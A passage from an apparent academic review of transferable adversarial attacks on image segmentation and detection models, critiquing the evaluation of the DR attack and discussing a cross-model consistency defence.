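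Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, found that existing attacks on SAM and SAM2, including ones that target features, worked poorly on SAM3. The more these attacks lowered the model's confidence that the object was present, the more damage they did. Their method lowers that confidence for text, point and box prompts together, and disrupts the memory that SAM3 uses to follow objects through video. With text prompts, it reduced mIoU on video from 68.5 to 0 for SAM3, and from 68.7 to 1.3 for a newer version, SAM3.1.

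These two findings are compatible, because a feature term can strengthen a combined attack without being enough on its own. But both papers provide little evidence about cross-task transfer, because their perturbations were computed with full access to SAM3 and the transfer they demonstrate is mainly to its variants and to video.

Using several surrogates is another way to reach unfamiliar targets. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) reports that perturbations from a single surrogate failed to transfer to arbitrary targets, while a weighted group of surrogates did better and could fool both detectors and segmentation models with one image. Its detection tests mostly required the target to report a category chosen by the attacker, which is much harder than making the target fail in any way, as DR aims to do. They also allowed up to ten queries to the target, while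 DR uses none.

### The original experiments as a fair test

A fair evaluation of a transfer attack compares it with attacks of the same type, uses the same settings for every attack, measures how visible the changes are, and makes realistic assumptions about the target. The original DR experiments only partly meet these requirements.

DR attacks features, but all its original baselines raised a classifier's loss, even though at least one earlier feature attack designed to work across tasks, by Naseer and colleagues, was available. The comparison with PGD tests the value of moving from the output to a middle layer, but it does not test whether flattening is the best thing to do there. A fair comparison would also give every attack the same add-ons. Ding and colleagues gave every baseline momentum and random resizing, whereas Lu and colleagues gave them only to some of DR's baselines.

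The settings were equal in the long runs but not in the headline averages or the Google tests. Tuning was also unequal, because Lu and colleagues searched for DR's best layer while most of the baselines used standard settings from earlier work.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equally visible changes. A common measure of the difference is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a higher value means a closer match to the original:

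$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change to a pixel value. If an attack moves every value by 16, the PSNR is 24.0 decibels. If the changes are spread evenly over 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, the PSNR is 28.3, even though the budget is the same. An attack that takes 20 small steps may use less of its budget than one that takes 100 large steps, so the two attacks may also differ in how strong their perturbations are.

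Haleta and colleagues found that their dispersion-raising attack usually caused more damage than DR but had a slightly worse PSNR, meaning it distorted the images slightly more. They describe DR's perturbations as mostly dull grey areas, like the faults of a cheap camera, and their own as brighter and more colourful. Their paper gives no comparison with the label-based attacks.

The attack never used the target's gradients or sent it trial images, which was realistic in an important respect. The choice of layer was less realistic, because Lu and colleagues judged it partly by its effect on models that were also targets in the main tests. A cleaner design would choose the layer using one group of models and report results on another. Lu and colleagues also kept only ImageNet photographs that had been classified correctly, which an attacker without labels could not do.

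Scoring an attack on each target separately ignores the possibility that a system with several models can compare their outputs. Chen and colleagues built a defence that counts how often a detector and a segmentation model find the same object in the same place, and flags images on which they disagree. For all 30 pairs of models, the defence had at least an 85% chance of ranking an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, and for the best pairs the chance was 99.9%. It was still about 95% against an attack designed to fool both models consistently.

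The defence might respond differently to DR. The PGD perturbations often made the two models detect different false objects, while DR, judging by its sample images, seems to make objects vanish. If both models detected nothing, there would be no objects to compare, and the result would depend on whether the system flagged an empty scene as suspicious.
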